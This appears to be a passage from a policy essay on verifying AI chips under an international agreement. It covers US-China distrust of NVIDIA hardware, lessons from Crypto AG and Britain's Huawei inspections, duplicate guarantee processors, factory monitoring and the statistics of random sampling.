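China's purchases are mixed evidence of how much it distrusts American chips. After President Trump allowed sales of the more powerful H200 in December 2025, Chinese firms ordered about two million for 2026, nearly three times NVIDIA's stock. In January, Beijing restricted purchases to special cases such as university research. BGR's *China Is Cracking Down On Nvidia Graphics Cards (For Good Reasons)* (2026) reports that experts disagreed about whether the government was worried about security, wanted to help Chinese chipmakers or wanted leverage in trade talks.

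In November, NVIDIA was selling only small numbers of H200s to China because Beijing had been slow to approve purchases, according to *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (2026), a New York Times investigation published in The Business Times. Eastland reports that NVIDIA has since stopped selling them there.

Parts of China's defence establishment were less cautious. The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA* (2026) compared NVIDIA's list of Chinese partners with government procurement records. Since 2022, at least 23 of those partners had won contracts to supply organisations that Washington had blacklisted for their military ties, including a unit of the People's Liberation Army. In some tenders, the buyers requested NVIDIA chips or chips with matching specifications. The records show that some military buyers wanted NVIDIA products, but they don't prove that anyone delivered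 them.

A state can use a rival's chips despite deep distrust. A military laboratory can keep an American chip off every outside network so that it can't send secrets abroad or receive a shutdown command. That precaution doesn't help a Chinese verifier judge reports from American data centres. Beijing could therefore be content to use NVIDIA's chips in its own laboratories and still refuse to rely on their reports from data centres in Texas.

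According to Transformer, NVIDIA thinks that suspicion of either backdoors or tracking could drive foreign customers away. CSIS compares this risk with the one facing the F-35, an American fighter jet. Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have cancelled or reconsidered purchases, partly because they fear American control through the jet's software. CSIS expects that chipmakers in Europe or Israel could win customers by appearing more neutral, even if their products were no better. Supporters of location checks answer that the proposed mechanisms wouldn't slow a chip down or collect its users' data. Even if they are right, chipmakers may lose sales, because customers can reject a chip over a feature they only suspect it has.

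An arms control agreement could change the commercial incentives. If states allowed large data centres to use only chips that other members could verify, customers would want the reporting function and would want someone other than the American government to vouch for it. The United States would be reluctant to let Chinese engineers study the design of its best chips. A separate guarantee processor could reduce this concern, because reviewers could examine the small processor that makes the reports without seeing the design of the AI chip beside it.

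### A Chinese standard in place of a foreign one

China has faced a similar choice before. In the 2000s, computer makers began fitting a small security chip called a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which stores measurements of a computer's software and can sign them so that someone can check them remotely. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry consortium founded by American companies, wrote the specification. In 2007, China's cryptography regulator published its own specification for a Trusted Cryptography Module, which did much the same job with Chinese algorithms.

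The motives were again mixed, since a national standard also helps national chipmakers. But the outcome was better than complete separation, because the next version of the foreign standard, TPM 2.0, let manufacturers choose between sets of algorithms, including the Chinese ones. A Chinese company could then build a chip that accepted the same commands as a Western one but used cryptography that Beijing had approved.

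Rivals might agree on a common format for AI chips' reports while each insists on its own algorithms and manufacturers. Verifiers would have to support both sets. A common format would let Washington read a report from a Chinese chip, but it would give no evidence that the chip's designers were honest.

### What Crypto AG's customers could not see

For decades, the Swiss company Crypto AG was the best-known seller of machines for encrypting government messages. Its customers included Iran, India, Pakistan and Argentina. In 1970, the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought the company. They had many of its machines use encryption weak enough for their codebreakers to read. The Germans sold their share in the 1990s, and the CIA kept its share until 2018. The *Washington Post* and the German broadcaster ZDF revealed the ownership in February 2020, and the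 *Post* reported that the company had sold equipment to more than 120 countries.

The machines passed every test an ordinary customer would think of. They scrambled messages and made them readable again at the other end. The weakness was in the mathematics, and only a skilled cryptographer looking for it had much chance of finding it. A rigged AI chip could likewise send well-formed reports on time for years.

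Buying security chips from a neutral country isn't enough to make an agreement secure. Governments bought rigged encryption machines from Crypto AG partly because Switzerland was neutral. The Soviet Union and China never bought from the company because they suspected it had links to the West. Most of the governments it deceived had fewer experts and fewer alternatives.

Suspicion didn't always make customers leave, either. Iran arrested one of the company's salesmen, Hans Bühler, in 1992 and held him for nine months, but according to the *Post* it began buying the machines again almost immediately. A state with no good substitute may keep using equipment it doesn't trust. If it used AI chips on those terms, its participation in an agreement would be poor evidence that it believed the reports.

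### What Britain learned from inspecting Huawei

Britain tried to examine a foreign supplier's products thoroughly. In 2010, Huawei opened a centre in Banbury where staff with British security clearance could study the telecommunications equipment it sold in Britain and read the source code, the human-readable form of its software. Huawei paid for the centre and employed the staff, and from 2014 an oversight board led by a senior British security official reported on the centre's work.

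The board's reports became less reassuring as the staff learned more. In 2018, the board said it could offer only limited assurance that Britain could manage the national security risks. The 2019 report described further serious faults in Huawei's engineering. One product contained 70 complete copies of a common encryption library, in four versions. The National Cyber Security Centre, the government's technical authority, did not believe that the Chinese state had planted the defects, but they were still dangerous because anyone who found them could exploit them.

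The staff also struggled to confirm that British networks were running the code they had read. When they built the software themselves, the result didn't reliably match what Huawei had shipped. Attestation could help with part of this problem. If reviewers can build identical firmware from the source code every time, they can compute the firmware's fingerprint and compare it with the one each chip reports. They would still have to trust the part of the chip that measures the firmware.

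In July 2020, Britain banned purchases of new Huawei equipment for 5G mobile networks from the end of that year and ordered operators to remove existing Huawei equipment from those networks by the end of 2027. New American sanctions were likely to force Huawei to replace many of its chips, and the National Cyber Security Centre doubted that it could keep managing the risk. Almost ten years of inspection had given Britain detailed knowledge of Huawei's products, but those products were about to change. An AI agreement would face the same problem with each new generation of chips, and a dispute between two other states might force a supplier to redesign a chip.

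Britain published the board's reports, so other governments could use their conclusions for free. If thirty states each wanted their own centre for each of four suppliers, they would need 120 centres, and each supplier would have to show its source code in thirty of them.

### Designs that both sides might accept

Aarne and Petrie also consider how rivals could come to trust a guarantee processor. They expect states to begin with a "better-than-nothing" standard based on existing products. Commercial designs have drawbacks for this purpose because chipmakers hurry to release new models, few buyers can judge how secure the chips are, and the security functions are often hard to separate from the rest of the chipmaker's technology.

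Open designs would allow more scrutiny. Aarne and Petrie suggest drawing on projects such as OpenTitan, a public design for a security chip, and seL4, a small operating-system core whose code has been mathematically proven to meet its specification. But publishing a design may not expose every weakness. Aarne and Petrie cite speculation that the NSA deliberately weakened DES and Dual_EC_DRBG, two American encryption standards that anyone could read. International reviewers could therefore ask the designers to justify each choice, which would make odd choices easier to spot.

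If some states still weren't satisfied, they could design a new processor together from scratch. A participant that couldn't explain why it preferred one option would have to accept another. Aarne and Petrie think joint design might be most useful for the tamper-proof enclosure, since experts have better methods for checking software and circuit designs than for checking physical defences. Joint design could also be slow. According to Cankaya, three decades of work on nuclear arms control produced mutual trust only in extremely simple chips, which is a strong reason for caution.

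The remaining option requires less agreement. Each bloc makes its own guarantee processor to the same specification, and everything passes through both. If their outputs differ, the device locks down. A backdoor that American engineers hid in their processor would achieve nothing unless the Chinese processor behaved the same way. The two processors would need a shared enclosure, or two nested enclosures, one from each bloc.

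Third states could trust this arrangement without trusting either bloc, provided that the two didn't collude. In Aarne and Petrie's example, duplication raises the security overhead from 5% to 10%. If overhead is measured as a share of chip price, the second processor adds $1,500 to a $30,000 chip. For four million chips, that is $6 billion, or 300 times the yearly cost of the joint body in the earlier cost model. This expense depends on the number of chips, so a new member that trusts the existing processors adds to it only through its own chips. But if thirty states each demanded their own processor at the same price, the overhead would be 150%.

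Duplicate processors also share a weakness with keys that need two signatures, because either bloc can block a report, although both must cooperate to forge one. If a mismatch locks the device, China or the United States could stop chips in Brazil by making its own processor give a different result. An agreement that only required reports could avoid this by letting the chip keep running and marking its report as disputed. Brazil would have to explain the disputed report, but its data centre would still work.

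Two processors that work as intended could also both produce false reports, because they can report only what they observe of the AI chip beside them, and one bloc's company may have designed that chip to give them false readings. Recomputing a random sample of the chip's work on other machines would provide a separate check.

Chinese engineers could design the enclosures that protect chips in American data centres, and American engineers could design those for chips in China. Each side would have good reason to make its enclosures hard for the other to open. Aarne and Petrie would not exchange design roles for the guarantee processor itself, because one bloc might use a deliberate flaw in the processor's licensing function to restrict the other's chips.

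### Watching the factory

A secure design gives no assurance if the factory makes something else. Aarne and Petrie propose that representatives of each major bloc and security cameras monitor production. Where possible, the machines would be able to make only the approved design, and changing it would require an inspector's permission. Someone other than the manufacturer would test every guarantee processor. Processors would be randomly assigned to testing laboratories and customers, so a saboteur couldn't send a bad batch to a friendly laboratory or a chosen data centre.

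They would also test a small random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand, much more thoroughly. Laboratories would try to provoke unexpected behaviour, check that each device disables itself when someone tampers with it, and photograph the circuits of at least some chips in great detail.

The formula for spot checks at a declared site also applies here, with *p* now the share of devices sampled and *n* the number compromised. With 1,000 compromised devices and a sample of one in a thousand, the chance of including at least one is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. A footnote in the paper correctly gives 63% as the chance of catching such a batch, but it labels the formula as the probability that none is sampled, which is about 37%.

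| Compromised devices | Sample of 1 in 1,000 | Sample of 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 63% | More than 99.9% |
| 3,000 | 95% | More than 99.9% |
| 10,000 | More than 99.9% | More than 99.9% |

How well sampling protects against compromised chips depends on the attacker's goal. Training a large forbidden model would take many compromised chips, so sampling would probably expose the plan. Stealing a powerful model might take only one, which a sample of one chip in a thousand would almost certainly miss.

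The percentages also assume that a laboratory recognises every compromised device it examines. If the tests find the fault only half the time, the chance of catching at least one of 1,000 falls from 63% to 39%. Cankaya cites an experiment in which an electron microscope could hardly reveal an alteration, which suggests that the chance could be even lower for the most skilful attacks.

Sampling is cheap if everyone accepts the same results. A sample of one in a thousand from four million chips is 4,000 chips, and destroying them all in testing would cost $120 million. Two blocs that each took their own sample would use up twice as many, and thirty states would use up 120,000 chips worth $3.6 billion, or 3% of the total. The states would learn more than from a single sample, but they could get the same information by pooling results if they trusted one another's laboratories.

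### Could two blocs do the work alone?

Aarne and Petrie give a reason to think this work would eventually need an international body or forum. Early versions could be improvised, but they expect worries about possible attacks to grow until improvisation is no longer acceptable. This is a prediction about what states would want. They don't compare such a body with a well-organised arrangement between two blocs, and parts of their paper suggest that two blocs could do much of this work.

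Their duplicate processors, for instance, work best with only two blocs. They also say that an international body, each key member state independently, or both could oversee production. American and Chinese inspectors could work in the same factory and report separately to their governments. A "forum" could be as small as the Standing Consultative Commission, where American and Soviet delegations met in private at least twice a year to handle disputes over their countries' 1972 arms control agreements. The commission had no inspectors of its own and no independent power to decide who was right.

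Deciding which chips count as relevant to AI may not need a large institution either. The US government has already defined such chips for export control. According to Aarne and Petrie, its October 2023 definition covered the right chips well enough that buyers who had been avoiding the rules legally turned to smuggling. Any such definition will need frequent revision, and nothing in existing chips can stop a state with its own factories from producing unprotected ones. The states with factories therefore have to agree to each change, but there are few of them. If each belonged to one of two blocs, two delegations could negotiate the definition.

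Factory inspections would be harder to arrange between pairs of states. TSMC is based in Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its territory. The Taiwanese government would be alarmed at Chinese officials walking through the island's most valuable plants, and TSMC's customers would worry about keeping their designs secret. Inspectors from an international body might be easier to admit. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites in Taiwan even though Taiwan is not a member.

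A two-bloc arrangement would also be fragile. If one side withdrew its inspectors after a dispute over tariffs, its government would have nobody in the factory it trusted, and it might distrust chips made during the dispute for as long as they were in use. An independent staff could keep sealing and sampling devices while the governments argued, provided both had agreed to this in advance.

This makes a joint body useful, but two blocs could probably manage without one if they controlled all the important factories, accepted each other's inspectors and kept politics out of production. The last condition looks the hardest to meet. China has "millions of domestic chips", according to an NVIDIA spokesperson quoted by The Wire China, so the arrangement would have to cover Chinese factories as well as TSMC's.

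### Would other states accept the result?

Indonesia or Brazil would have no processor of its own in the chips and perhaps no inspector in the factory. Each would have to rely on the rivalry between the two blocs, which is quite a good safeguard against forged reports. To deceive everyone else, the United States and China would have to trust each other with a damaging secret that either could later reveal to embarrass the other. The Crypto AG case shows that two governments can keep such a secret for decades, although those two were allies.

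Smaller states have more reason to fear an open agreement between the blocs than a backdoor. Two powers that both wanted to slow the spread of advanced AI might require chips in other countries to have a licence from each of them. The duplicate processors could enforce this rule just by working as designed.

States that import AI chips already depend on supplier states in other ways. In November 2026, the United States began requiring licences for AI chips bound for Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, according to ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand*. Smuggling was a serious concern. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, told ChinaTalk that south-east Asia had become a major centre for it, and that the four states there were importing far more AI chips than the size of their economies would suggest. But a legitimate data centre in Malaysia now has to wait for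 approval from US officials, over whom Malaysian voters have no influence.

Such a state would probably accept verified chips if the alternative were to have none, much as some of Crypto AG's customers kept buying machines they had doubts about. To believe the chips' reports, it would also need its own evidence. It could test a random sample of each delivery. If 3% of a 10,000-chip delivery were compromised, a sample of 100 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one compromised chip. At $30,000 a chip, the sample would cost $3 million if the tests destroyed it.

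Few small states have a laboratory that can examine an advanced chip properly, and building one for a single yearly delivery would be wasteful. Twenty small states could pay for a laboratory together, choose its director and send it chips from all their deliveries. This joint body of buyers would not need the United States or China as members.
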